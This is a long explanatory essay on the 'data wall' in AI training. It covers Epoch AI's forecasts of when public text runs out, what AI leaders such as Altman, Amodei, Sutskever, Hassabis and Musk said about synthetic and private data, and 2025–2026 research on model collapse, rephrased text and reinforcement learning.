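# What AI leaders say about private and synthetic data as answers to the data wall

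## Why training data was expected to run out

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, get most of their knowledge from text that people have posted publicly online. The supply of that text is limited, and for years developers have trained each generation of models on a larger share of it. The data wall is the point at which training can no longer grow by adding new public human text. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, have all spoken since 2023 about what might come after it. Much of the discussion concerns two possible answers, which are synthetic data generated by models and private data held by companies or individuals.

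### How a model uses text

Developers begin with pre-training, in which the model goes through a very large collection of text and predicts each next token, usually a fragment of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Ordinary web pages can serve as training material because the text itself contains the answers, so nobody has to label it. One token is about 0.8 of an English word, so a 1,000-word article is about 1,250 tokens.

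Other kinds of training follow. Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes the whole sequence for one model. The company pre-trained the model on 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed human text, then continued with 3.55 trillion tokens that leaned towards science, mathematics and code. It then taught the model to reason by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, each attempt is scored, and training shifts the model towards the attempts that scored well.

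The need for thirty trillion tokens comes from a regularity that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. They found that, for a fixed budget of computation, the best results come from a model with about one parameter for every 20 tokens of training text. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. If C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, then C ≈ 6ND and D ≈ 20N, so D ≈ √(20C/6). The right amount of text therefore grows with the square root of the computation, and a developer who quadruples the computation should double the text.

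Many developers deliberately go well past that ratio, a practice called overtraining. A smaller model costs less to serve to customers, and extra text makes up for some of the missing parameters. Microsoft AI's main models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token. The company trains them on 500 to 1,000 tokens per active parameter, though it considers 100 to 200 near the optimum for that design. Models built to be cheap to run therefore use up text faster than the square-root rule would suggest.

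### Private, synthetic and RL-generated data

Private data is data that is not on the public web, such as company records, emails, messages and users' chats with AI systems. A developer can train a model on it if the owner agrees. Developers can also use private data without training, through retrieval, which gives the model documents to read when it answers and leaves its parameters unchanged. For example, a lawyer's chatbot can look up a contract in the firm's files.

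Synthetic data is training data that a model wrote or rewrote. A model might turn a messy web page into a clean explanation, or invent textbook exercises. The long-standing worry is model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy when developers repeatedly train models on model output instead of human data.

RL-generated data is a kind of synthetic data, though people often speak of the two as separate. It consists of a model's scored attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning. The scores come from a checker, which may be a test, a program or a grader (sometimes another model). Developers often place the tasks in an RL environment, a simulated workplace or task with a scoring rule. A typical environment might contain a copy of a software project with a bug, and the checker runs the project's tests to see whether the model has fixed it.

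In reinforcement learning (RL), people supply the problems and a way to check the answers, and a small amount of this material can produce a lot of training data. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, gives an estimate in a footnote for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems led to trillions of tokens of generated data, a ratio on the order of 100,000 to one. Someone can therefore consistently doubt that a model can learn much from its own essays and still expect a great deal from RL.

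### The forecast

The best-known dates for the data wall also come from Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) compared the supply of public text with the growth of training sets to estimate the year when training sets would be as large as the supply. They first projected that high-quality text would run out by 2024. In June 2024 they revised the paper heavily and moved the date later. Their summary of the revision, *Will we run out of data?* (2024), attributes the change to two findings by other researchers. First, carefully filtered web text trained models better than curated collections of books and papers, which raised the estimate of high-quality text about five-fold. Second, models could train on the same text several times without much loss, which raised the estimate another two- to five-fold.

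The revised estimate starts from the indexed web, the part that search engines cover. Villalobos and colleagues used Google's index as a proxy and put its size at about 250 billion pages. They took the average page to hold 7,000 bytes of plain text and each token to be four bytes, which gives about 440 trillion tokens. The published median is 510 trillion because they ran simulations to account for the uncertainty in each figure. The 95% interval is wide, from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

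Most of this text is poor. Villalobos and colleagues drew on experiments in which researchers trained models on web text filtered more and more strictly. They judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of the text, after removing duplicates, without much harm to performance. They also accounted for training on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues had found in 2023 that training on a text four times is about as good as having four times as much new text, but that the benefit of further repetition falls quickly. Their results put the maximum gain from repetition between three-fold and fifteen-fold. Villalobos and colleagues capped it at five-fold because the higher figures would require an extremely wasteful training run.

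To forecast demand, they fitted a trend to about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024 and found that training sets had grown about 2.4-fold a year. They gave that trend half the weight in the forecast and gave the other half to a projection from computing power, based on the square-root rule. The projection agrees with the trend until about 2030, then slows as chips, electricity and money become harder to find. They expected supply to grow much more slowly than demand, with the indexed web growing by no more than 10% a year.

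A reader can redo the central calculation by hand. Keeping 20% of 510 trillion tokens leaves 102 trillion, and using those four times gives an effective supply of about 400 trillion. Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the supply is about 27 times the size of its training set. At a growth rate of 2.4-fold a year, training sets would reach that size in a little under four years, in early 2028. Villalobos and colleagues give 2028 as their median year and 2026 to 2032 as the likely range.

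The date depends little on the size of the supply. If only 10% of the web is usable and repetition gains nothing, the supply is 51 trillion tokens, and the trend reaches it in about a year and a half. If 40% is usable and can be used five times, the supply is 1,020 trillion tokens, and the trend reaches it in just under five years. A supply twenty times as large therefore delays the date by less than three and a half years. Villalobos similarly told the journalist Nicola Jones, for a Nature feature in December 2024, that even ten times as much data allows only about three years of scaling. A new source of text would have to be enormous to postpone the data wall for long, unless growth itself slows.

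Overtraining brings the date forward. Villalobos and colleagues projected that five-fold overtraining would use up the supply by 2027, and 100-fold overtraining by 2025. They estimated that Meta had overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 ten-fold.

The estimate of supply counts everything on the web, whether or not the owners will let anyone train on it. Jones reported an audit by Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleagues of the best and most heavily used web sources in three common training collections. Site owners had closed less than 3% of the tokens in those sources to crawlers, the programs that gather web pages, in 2023, and between 20% and 33% in 2024. By the calculation above, losing a third of the supply would make the data run out about half a year sooner.

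### What the forecast does not predict

Villalobos and colleagues forecast when a single training run could use all the public human text, and they wrote that this need not hold up progress at that time. Headlines about AI "running out of data" tend to suggest that progress stops in 2028, which the forecast did not predict. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Villalobos's co-authors, did call the shortage of data "a serious bottleneck" in an interview for O'Brien (2024), *The AI gold rush is hitting a 'bottleneck'*. He was concerned that developers short of data could no longer scale up their models efficiently, which is a weaker claim than saying they could not improve them.

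A developer can add parameters without adding training text. In a simple model of this approach, Villalobos and colleagues found that the gains could match those from up to a hundred-fold increase in computation balanced between parameters and data before levelling off. Hiring people to write more text is less promising. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce about 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

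They had more hope for other kinds of data. One possibility was images and video, although in 2024 they thought the existing stock was too small to prevent a shortage. Another was private text, but they estimated that it would delay the date by only about a year and a half and doubted that any one developer could use it at scale. They considered synthetic data among the most promising routes because of results in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the answer. They could not tell whether it would work as well for ordinary prose. They thought a shortage would bring money and effort to all these methods, and wrote, "we expect such efforts to succeed".

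### What has happened since

Epoch AI revisited this 2024 forecast in September 2025, in the report that Google DeepMind commissioned. It put the growth of training sets slightly higher, at 2.7-fold a year, and still thought that the largest training runs could use all public human text before 2030. It did not expect this to stop the growth of computation, because either synthetic data or images, audio and video could fill the gap. It also expected human-written training sets to grow more slowly as developers moved computation towards RL. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, still cites the 2024 forecast's range of 2026 to 2032.

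Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training set sizes of several of their largest models. Other developers still do, and *Synthetic Pretraining Tracker* (2026), a running table of models whose parameters anyone can download, lists many of the figures up to February 2026. Alibaba trained Qwen 2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens in 2024 and Qwen3 on 36 trillion in 2025. Meta used about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, also in 2025. For 2026, the tracker lists 28.5 trillion for GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. DeepSeek reports more than 32 trillion for its V4 models, and Microsoft AI reports about 33.6 trillion across both training stages.

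| Year | 2.4-fold growth from Llama 3 (trillion tokens) | Among the largest disclosed sets (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 15 | 18 (Qwen 2.5) |
| 2025 | 36 | about 40 (Llama 4 Scout) |
| 2026 | 86 | 33.6 (MAI-Thinking-1) |
| 2027 | 207 | |
| 2028 | 498 | |

The disclosed training sets kept up with the trend in 2025, then fell well behind it. They are also far smaller than the estimated supply. Microsoft AI's total is about a third of the 102 trillion usable tokens in the worked sum, before any repetition. Good text may be scarcer than Epoch's researchers thought, developers may have found RL a better use of their computers, or the largest training sets may now belong to companies that don't disclose them. The public figures don't show which explanation is right. If training sets have stopped growing at the old rate, much of the web may still be unused after 2028, but that would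 not show that text had been plentiful.

A data shortage can have effects long before the data runs out. According to Forethought's September 2026 essay *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, limits on the quantity and quality of data are already somewhat reducing what developers gain from larger pre-training runs. By the same account, progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more good internet text, though new techniques such as RL kept up the overall pace.

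Forethought distinguishes three meanings of "more data". Quantity means more of what a developer already has, such as more Wikipedia pages. Quality means better examples of the same skills, such as an expert's worked solutions to hard mathematical problems. Coverage means knowledge or skills that the collection lacks altogether. For example, a collection may hold thousands of finished financial models but no record of how anyone built one. Villalobos and colleagues measured quantity, adjusted for quality, but did not determine which valuable skills can't be learned from the public web.

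## What the leaders said from 2023 to January 2025

### Altman and Amodei in 2023

By the spring of 2023, interviewers were already asking the heads of AI companies what they would do when internet text ran out. At the Sohn Investment Conference on 9 May 2023, Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, told Altman that some people argued developers were already training on roughly all of the internet's tokens and could not increase that another hundredfold. According to AssemblyAI's machine transcript, Altman answered that it should be all right as long as developers got over the "synthetic data event horizon", the point where a model is smart enough to write good training data. He said the naive plan of scaling up on internet tokens would run out, "but that's not the plan".

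Altman did not claim that models had already crossed that horizon, and his other answers suggest he had not decided how much depended on it. Collison asked whether he would rather make training or running models ten times more efficient. Altman said it depended partly on how important synthetic data turned out to be, presumably because a model has to run to write data, and then chose running. He also thought models now needed feedback from smart experts in some fields. OpenAI was studying how much a model could learn from one expert's judgement if it did some of its own RL, which he called "a very open question". Collison also asked what would explain a plateau, if one came, and suggested too little data or computation. Altman thought the most likely cause would instead be some hidden limit in the models' design.

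Villalobos and colleagues report that Amodei saw a 10% chance that a lack of data would stall the scaling of AI systems. They cite the journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, so the figure probably comes from The New York Times' *Dario Amodei, C.E.O. of Anthropic, on the Paradoxes of A.I. Safety* (2023), a podcast episode of 21 July. It is easy to confuse with his estimate, from the same month, of the chance that AI as a whole would go wrong. He put that at "maybe 10% or 20%" in a conference interview printed in Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023).

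In the August 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked what the explanation would be if progress levelled off below human level. Amodei said that running out of data was one practical possibility, and that on a naive view developers were "not that far" from it. But he said, "My guess is that this will not be a blocker," because the world holds many sources of data and developers have many ways to generate more. He added that it might be better if data did turn out to be one. He said there were reasons he shouldn't go into the details, and when Patel asked whether he meant images and other media, he replied only that there were many ways to do it.

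In the same interview, Amodei said developers would have to fall back on some kind of RL if predicting the next word ever stopped working. He said this would slow them down because somebody has to design the scoring.

Amodei told the investor Anjney Midha that the most expensive models then cost about $100 million, and that developers might spend as much as $10 billion on one in 2025 (Amodei and Midha 2023, *Improving AI*). He also cited the square-root rule, by which a hundredfold rise in computation requires ten times as much data, and he expected computation to rise faster than spending because chips were improving. He thought developers could easily make code a much larger share of the data. Python code had made up perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the web text used to train GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and the model had still learned to write simple programs.

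Neither man offered private data as the answer in these interviews, though both their companies had an interest in it. Amodei told the Fortune conference that Anthropic did not train on customers' data unless they wanted it to. Speaking with Midha, he was enthusiastic about two uses of private data that involve retrieval rather than training: customers uploading contracts and financial statements for the model to read, and models searching very large databases.

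In November 2023, six months after Altman had pointed investors to synthetic data, OpenAI also asked for private data. It announced a programme called Data Partnerships, which asked organisations for large datasets that the public could not already find easily online. Partners could help build an open dataset for anyone to train on, or supply a private one for OpenAI's own models. OpenAI particularly wanted long-form writing and conversations, and said that it was not looking for sensitive or personal information. The request shows that OpenAI thought such data worth having, but not how much it expected to get or what difference the data would make.

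### Altman and Amodei in 2024

Altman returned to the subject on 30 May 2024, speaking by video at AI for Good, a United Nations summit in Geneva. OpenAI had just begun training its next model. His interviewer, Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*, assumed that much of its training data would be synthetic, since the web was now full of text written by models, and asked whether this might corrupt the system. Altman replied that developers need high-quality data, and that both synthetic and human data can be bad. He felt that OpenAI had what it needed for the next model. Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024) provides a machine transcript of his reply, and The Decoder's *Sam Altman says OpenAI has enough data to train the next generation* quotes the main lines in the same words.

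Thompson then asked whether OpenAI had generated massive amounts of synthetic data for training. Altman said it had generated lots for experiments, but he doubted this was the way forward. He said it would be "very strange" if the best method were to generate a quadrillion tokens and feed them back in. A quadrillion tokens is about twice Epoch AI's estimate for the whole indexed web, and nearly 70 times the training set of Llama 3. Altman found the idea inefficient and thought the real question was how a model could learn more from less data.

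Altman's two statements are compatible, but his emphasis changed. In 2023 he focused on whether models could write good enough data. By 2024 he assumed that some synthetic data was good, but doubted that generating large amounts of it could make up for a shortage of text. That doubt applies most directly to unchecked text that a model writes and then trains on. Altman did not discuss RL in this exchange.

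Amodei was more specific on Lex Fridman's podcast on 11 November 2024, a date given by Willison (2024), quoting Bloomberg. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he compared scaling to a chemical reaction with three ingredients: larger networks, longer training and more data. If one runs out, the reaction stops. When Fridman asked what would be to blame if scaling slowed, Amodei first named data. He said the internet may hold hundreds of trillions of words, but much of that is repetitive or drivel written for search engines, and in future more of it may come from AI. He thought a shortage was possible, but "like most of the limits, I would bet against it".

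This time he named ways round it. He said Anthropic was working on using models to generate data, either more of the kinds it already had or from scratch, and he guessed that other companies were too. His example was DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which went from no ability at the board game Go to above human level by playing against itself, without any human games to learn from. He described the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as another kind of synthetic data combined with RL. He guessed that one of these methods would get round the limit, "or there may be other sources of data that are available". Those sources could include private data, but he did not say what he had in mind.

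AlphaGo Zero is strong evidence that a system can improve without human examples, but Go is an unusually favourable case. The rules determine who has won, so every game can be scored without error. No such rules determine whether a legal opinion or a business plan is good. The example supports Amodei's bet only as far as developers can build good automated checks for other kinds of work.

His general reason for optimism was that developers had overcome each earlier objection. Sceptics had said that models would master grammar but not meaning, or sentences but not paragraphs, and running out of data was the latest objection. He admitted that this reasoning was "nothing but inductive inference". It is weaker for data than for the earlier objections, because a shortage of text follows from counting rather than from a guess about what networks can learn.

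### Sutskever's "peak data" talk

Sutskever gave the best-known statement of the problem on 13 December 2024, at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in Vancouver. He had left OpenAI earlier that year and founded Safe Superintelligence. The conference was giving its Test of Time award to *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, a 2014 paper he co-wrote, and he used the occasion to look back on a decade of work.

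Sutskever began with the "deep learning hypothesis" he had believed in 2014, which *The Future of AI* (ashishtele, 2024) recounts as the idea that a network with ten layers could do anything a person can do in a fraction of a second. Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* reports the accompanying advice, which was to train a large network on a large dataset, after which success was guaranteed. Pre-training applied that advice on a vast scale, but Sutskever said in 2024 that the supply of data had stopped growing.

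In the transcript from CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*, Sutskever says that pre-training "as we know it will unquestionably end". He says that better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters of chips keep increasing the available computation, but "the data is not growing because we have but one internet". He calls data "the fossil fuel of AI", something that was created once and that developers now use, and says that developers have reached peak data.

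The comparison is partly right, because people wrote the web over decades for their own reasons and nobody can commission another. But training does not use up text. The next model can learn from the same pages, so a developer that has reached peak data keeps all the data it had and only stops gaining more. The supply is also still growing slightly, by at most 10% a year, the upper end of Epoch AI's range, though this is much slower than the growth of training sets.

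According to winnerineast's description of the recording, Sutskever then discussed possible next steps, including agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps), synthetic data, and using more computation when answering. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released three months earlier, was the obvious example of the last.

His support for synthetic data was tentative. He introduced all three ideas as other people's speculations, said they were good things to try, and called it a big challenge to work out what synthetic data even meant. *An observation on self play*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes him as touching on strategies that researchers were already pursuing and says the talk shed little light on his own current work. *Computing* presented the list more as a prediction, in which agents supported by synthetic data lead to superintelligence. The list did not include private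 data.

Sutskever's own suggestion was more abstract and came from biology. Among mammals, brain size rises with body size in a regular way, but human ancestors followed a different pattern. McKay reports in *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods* that Sutskever took this as a hint that AI might also find a new way to scale. The analogy is a reason to think another way could exist, but it doesn't indicate what that way is.

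Sutskever's step from "one internet" to the end of pre-training holds only if text beyond the public web is too scarce, too poor or too hard to get, a premise he did not supply. Developers had mostly been training on public text, and much writing is not public. Villalobos and colleagues made a second estimate of the supply from the number of internet users and how much text they upload, which includes pages that search engines can't reach. They got about 3,100 trillion tokens, six times their figure for the indexed web. Records that companies keep on their own machines would add to that.

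Sutskever is probably right that private text could not sustain the old rate of growth for long. If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, six times as much text would last only about two years longer, even if developers could obtain all of it. But token counts can't show whether models could learn things from private text that they don't learn from the web.

### Hassabis and Musk

Hassabis gave his warning at about the same time, in an interview with The New York Times shortly before he received his Nobel Prize. The Indian newspaper Business Standard ran a version of the story, by Metz and Mickle, on 5 January 2025 under the title *Artificial intelligence euphoria likely to fizzle out over lack of data*. It places the interview "last month" and Sutskever's talk "last week", so Hassabis probably spoke in November 2024, before Sutskever.

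He told them that "everyone in the industry is seeing diminishing returns". Returns had been extraordinary for three or four years, but "we are no longer getting the same progress". He still expected existing techniques to improve AI in some ways, but thought that matching the human brain would take entirely new ideas. Metz and Mickle write that he blamed a shortage of data, but they don't quote him mentioning data. They also interviewed 20 executives and researchers, and found a widespread belief that the industry had used up most of the text on the internet. The disclosed training sets were far smaller than Epoch AI's estimate of the usable text, so the interviewees may have meant most of the text worth having, or they may have known of larger sets.

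According to Metz and Mickle, Hassabis and others were responding by having models learn from trial and error, for example by working through math problems and finding which methods gave the right answer. Dylan Patel, chief analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Metz and Mickle that this works only where answers are "empirically true, like math and science", and that the humanities, the arts and moral questions are much harder.

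Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, made the boldest claim. In an interview streamed on 8 January 2025, he told Mark Penn, chief executive of the marketing company Stagwell, that AI training had exhausted "the cumulative sum of human knowledge" and that this had happened "basically last year". Rogelberg (2025), in *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data*, reports that he had in mind the entire internet, all books and every interesting video. Taken literally, Musk's claim is wrong, if only because human knowledge includes company records and skills that nobody has written down. He may have meant that the best public material was gone, which is harder to refute.

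He expected synthetic data to take over, and compared it to a model writing an essay and then grading it. But he warned of hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. The comparison suits unchecked prose better than mathematics. Rogelberg mentions AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind trained on 100 million generated examples. A program that follows the rules of geometry produced those examples, so their correctness did not depend on a model grading its own work.

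### Three claims that press reports merged

Headlines that winter made it easy to conclude that AI was about to stall. Business Standard's headline said the euphoria over AI was fizzling out for lack of data, and McKay's said Sutskever had announced the end of current training methods. These reports conflated three claims that need different evidence: that data is finite, that the gains from pre-training are shrinking, and that AI progress will stop.

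Nobody seriously disputed that public human text is finite. Altman had said in 2023 that internet tokens would run out, and Amodei had said that developers were not far from running out. They disagreed with Sutskever about how much this limit mattered.

The leaders did disagree about whether gains were shrinking. Hassabis said that everyone was seeing shrinking gains, while Altman had told the Geneva summit that OpenAI did not expect to be near a plateau. Neither published measurements with these remarks. Even if gains were shrinking, that would not show that text had run short. Amodei told Patel that a model learns the common patterns in language first, then learns some of the rarer ones each time its scale is multiplied. If that is right, developers have to keep multiplying their spending to get similar improvements, however much text they have.

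None of the five predicted that progress would stop. In the same talk, Sutskever said he expected superintelligent systems that reason and understand things from limited data, though he declined to say how or when. Hassabis wanted new ideas and was working on some. Amodei came closest to describing a halt when he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that models might stop improving as they grew, even with no shortage of data, for a reason nobody understood. He said he had seen no evidence of this so far.

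## How training on generated data fared in 2025 and 2026

By January 2025, several leaders had named synthetic data or RL as a way past the data wall, but their evidence came mostly from games and mathematics. Researchers have since compared human and generated text in controlled experiments, and developers have put much more computation into RL.

### How a model writes text for pre-training

Synthetic text for pre-training usually starts from something a person wrote. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta tested two common methods in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). For rephrasing, they had a seven-billion-parameter model rewrite pages from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, either as clear, Wikipedia-style prose or as questions and answers. For synthetic textbooks, they gave the same model only keywords and outlines drawn from the web, and it wrote chapters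 of about 450 tokens with explanations, examples and often exercises.

A rephrased page gets its facts from the original page, and a model improves the order and wording. A synthetic textbook gets most of its facts from the model's parameters, so anything the model has wrong or never learned will be wrong or missing in the textbook. Either way, the developer then trains a new model to predict the next token of the generated text, as with human text.

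### How a model learns from its own attempts

RL starts from a task and a checker. Suppose the task is to fix a bug, and the model makes 16 attempts. The checker runs the project's tests on each attempt and scores it 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If 4 pass, the average score is 0.25. Subtracting that average from each score gives +0.75 for a pass and -0.25 for a failure. Training then makes the steps in the passing attempts more probable and the steps in the failing attempts less probable, in proportion to those numbers.

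If all 16 attempts pass, or none do, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need a steady supply of tasks that the model solves some of the time, and harder ones as it improves. People supply the tasks and the checkers instead of the text.

The method is wasteful, as Sutskever explained in a November 2025 interview that Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever*. A model may take thousands or even hundreds of thousands of steps to produce a solution, and in the simplest form of RL it learns nothing until the checker has scored that solution. The same score applies to every step, including the bad steps in a good attempt. Sutskever expected developers to improve on this with value functions, which estimate partway through whether an attempt is going well. He pointed out that a chess player who loses a piece doesn't need to finish the game to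 know that the move was a mistake.

### Model collapse

The best-known evidence against training on generated text is older than these experiments. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) further trained a small pre-trained model, with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. They had it write an artificial dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process for several generations. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Training on the real articles lowered it from 115 to 34. Perplexity then rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations trained only on generated text, but the damage was minor when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation.

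Rare things disappear first when models train on generated data. Suppose a phrase occurs once in a million sentences, and a model that has learned this rate perfectly generates a million sentences to train the next model. The chance that none of them contains the phrase is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. If the phrase is missing, the next model can't learn it or reproduce it in training data for later models.

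But developers can keep their human text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained sequences of small language models on simple children's stories. Errors grew with every generation when each model's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to all the earlier data. The larger dataset alone did not explain the difference, because models trained on an equally large but wholly generated dataset still got worse, though more slowly.

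They also proved a version of this result for simple linear models. If new data replaces old, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulates, generation i adds error proportional to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.65, so the total error stays bounded.

This result removes the worst fear but doesn't show that generated text helps. OpenAI's models had written the original children's stories, so the experiment compared synthetic text with copies of it rather than with human text. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites findings that accumulating too much synthetic data can still leave a model worse than one trained only on real data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which regularly adding new real data prevented collapse.

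### Human, synthetic and mixed text compared

Kang and colleagues tested whether generated text helps when a developer uses it once, alongside human text. They trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens of web text, synthetic text or a mixture of the two. They measured how well each model predicted other human writing, including Wikipedia.

| Training text | Result against web text alone |
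|---|---|
| Rephrased pages only | No faster |
| One-third rephrased, two-thirds web | Equally good predictions 5 to 10 times faster, with larger training sets |
| Synthetic textbooks only | Clearly worse |
| One-third textbooks, two-thirds web | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two-thirds textbooks, one-third web | Worse |

The best share of rephrased text settled at about 30%, while the best share for textbooks was lower, often under 5% in the smaller runs. Text from an 8-billion-parameter model produced better models than text from a 3-billion-parameter one. Text from a 70-billion-parameter model did no better than text from the 8-billion one, and its Wikipedia-style rewrites did worse. Altman said in 2023 that a model must be smart enough to write good training data. That condition may be easier to meet than he implied, at least for rephrasing.

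At the old growth rate of 2.4-fold a year, a five- to ten-fold saving in text would cover 1.8 to 2.6 years of growth. That is more than Villalobos and colleagues expected from private text, but there are two reasons to discount it. First, the experiments used unfiltered human text, while commercial developers filter theirs heavily. Kang and colleagues compare Wikipedia-style rephrasing to aggressive filtering, so developers may already get part of the gain from filtering. Second, Microsoft AI's model was pre-trained on 150 times as much text as the largest of these runs, and Kang and colleagues found that larger models tolerated high shares of synthetic text less well.

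A second study is more encouraging about quantity, though only for mathematics. Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025) present SynthLLM, a method developed mainly at Microsoft, in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*. They picked about 520,000 mathematical documents from the web and had a model list the topics and concepts in each. They linked concepts that appeared in the same document, then took short random walks along the links to find new combinations. One model wrote questions about these combinations, with the closest documents as reference, and another wrote the answers. Together with simpler ways of writing questions, this produced 7.4 million examples, or 4.5 billion tokens.

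They used the examples to train pre-trained models further. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 71.3% on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, against 48.9% for Meta's own chat version of the same model. The error rate followed a formula closely enough to predict the largest runs from smaller ones:

error = E + B / (K + D^β)

D is the number of synthetic tokens, K is what the model already knew, and E is the error that would remain no matter how much synthetic data the model saw. B and β are fitted numbers that set how fast the error falls.

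Qin and colleagues report that gains level off near 300 billion tokens, but that figure comes from extending their curve to 67 times the data they trained on. On that curve, the 8-billion-parameter model would score 81.6% at 300 billion tokens and 83.2% at 4 trillion, so thirteen times as much data would add 1.6 points. The generated answers came from a specialist mathematics model nine times as large, and nobody checked them. Some of the gain therefore comes from a small model catching up with a larger one, and a laboratory can't get that gain for its best model.

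The study's most useful result for the data wall may come from a smaller test of how much useful training data can be generated from limited human text. Qin and colleagues generated up to 150 questions from each of 2,000 documents. Rewording existing questions soon stopped helping, while recombining concepts was still improving the model at 300,000 questions.

### More from the same data

In April 2025 the OpenAI team that trained GPT-4.5, then the company's largest model, said it was "no longer compute constrained on the best models we can produce". Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* identifies data as the new bottleneck, because the supply of good text had not kept pace with computation. A year earlier Altman had said the real question was how a model could learn more from less data, and the shortage gave OpenAI a practical reason to answer it.

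OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, relied less on pre-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won’t)* puts the cost of GPT-4.5 at around $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training, the later stages that include RL. It estimates that better post-training techniques could match that performance with only $20 million of pre-training. By the square-root rule, a model pre-trained with a tenth of the computation needs about a third as much text. These estimates come from outside OpenAI, but they suggest that better post-training can make up for a good deal of missing text.

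Hassabis also played down the shortage. At Davos in January 2026 he told Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, that there was some truth in the worry about data running out, but "you can wring more juice out of the existing architectures and data". He raised but did not answer the question of whether developers could create useful synthetic data. He said that Google DeepMind had never doubted its progress and had always seen great improvements, which is hard to reconcile with his remark a little over a year earlier that everyone in the industry was seeing diminishing returns.

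Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, went further in a June 2026 interview with Károly Zsolnai-Fehér, who presents the video series *Two Minute Papers*. According to digifella's *Jeff Dean on AI's Future* (2026), he rejected the idea that the world is running out of training data, pointing to unused video, synthetic data, repeated passes over the same data and algorithms that learn more from each example. Repeated passes are the best understood of these, and their benefit fades after about four. Better algorithms have no such known limit, but nobody can plan when they will be discovered.

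### Does practice carry over to other tasks?

In November 2025, Sutskever still held his "peak data" view. He told Patel that pre-training would run out of data because "the data is very clearly finite", and that developers would then need either a different kind of pre-training, RL, or something else. He had heard that every company had a team producing new RL environments, but he doubted whether skills learned in them would transfer, since "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people".

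He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for only 100 hours and also does well, and most people would expect that student to have the better career. He also suspected that developers unintentionally chose RL environments that resembled the public tests. That would help explain why a model can score well on hard tests and yet introduce a second bug when asked to fix one, then bring back the first.

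Amodei drew the opposite conclusion in February 2026, in Patel's *Dario Amodei*. He said Anthropic was seeing the same steady gains from RL as from pre-training, across a wide variety of tasks. Other companies had published results in which scores on mathematics contests rose roughly with the logarithm of training time, so each doubling of training time added about the same number of points. He expected training on a wider range of tasks to solve the problem of transfer, as broader data had in pre-training. GPT-1, trained on a narrow collection of fiction, did poorly on other kinds of text, and models began to generalise with GPT-2, which was trained on a broad sweep of the web. RL had started with mathematics contests, moved on to code and was now spreading to many other tasks. He said RL environments were not meant to teach every skill separately.

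The little public evidence on transfer favours Sutskever. The GPT-4.5 team found that teaching a model to reason better in one domain did not reliably help in others. Forethought judged in September 2026 that what models learn from RL still transfers only to a fairly limited extent. Amodei said Anthropic already saw substantial transfer from tasks with a checker to tasks without one, but he gave no measurements. If transfer stays weak, developers will have to build environments for each kind of work, which is one reason they buy records of real work.

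### When the checker is missing or wrong

Amodei still had a small doubt about tasks that nobody can easily check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. He gave AI a 90% chance of reaching what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and was almost certain that there was a reliable path for these tasks too.

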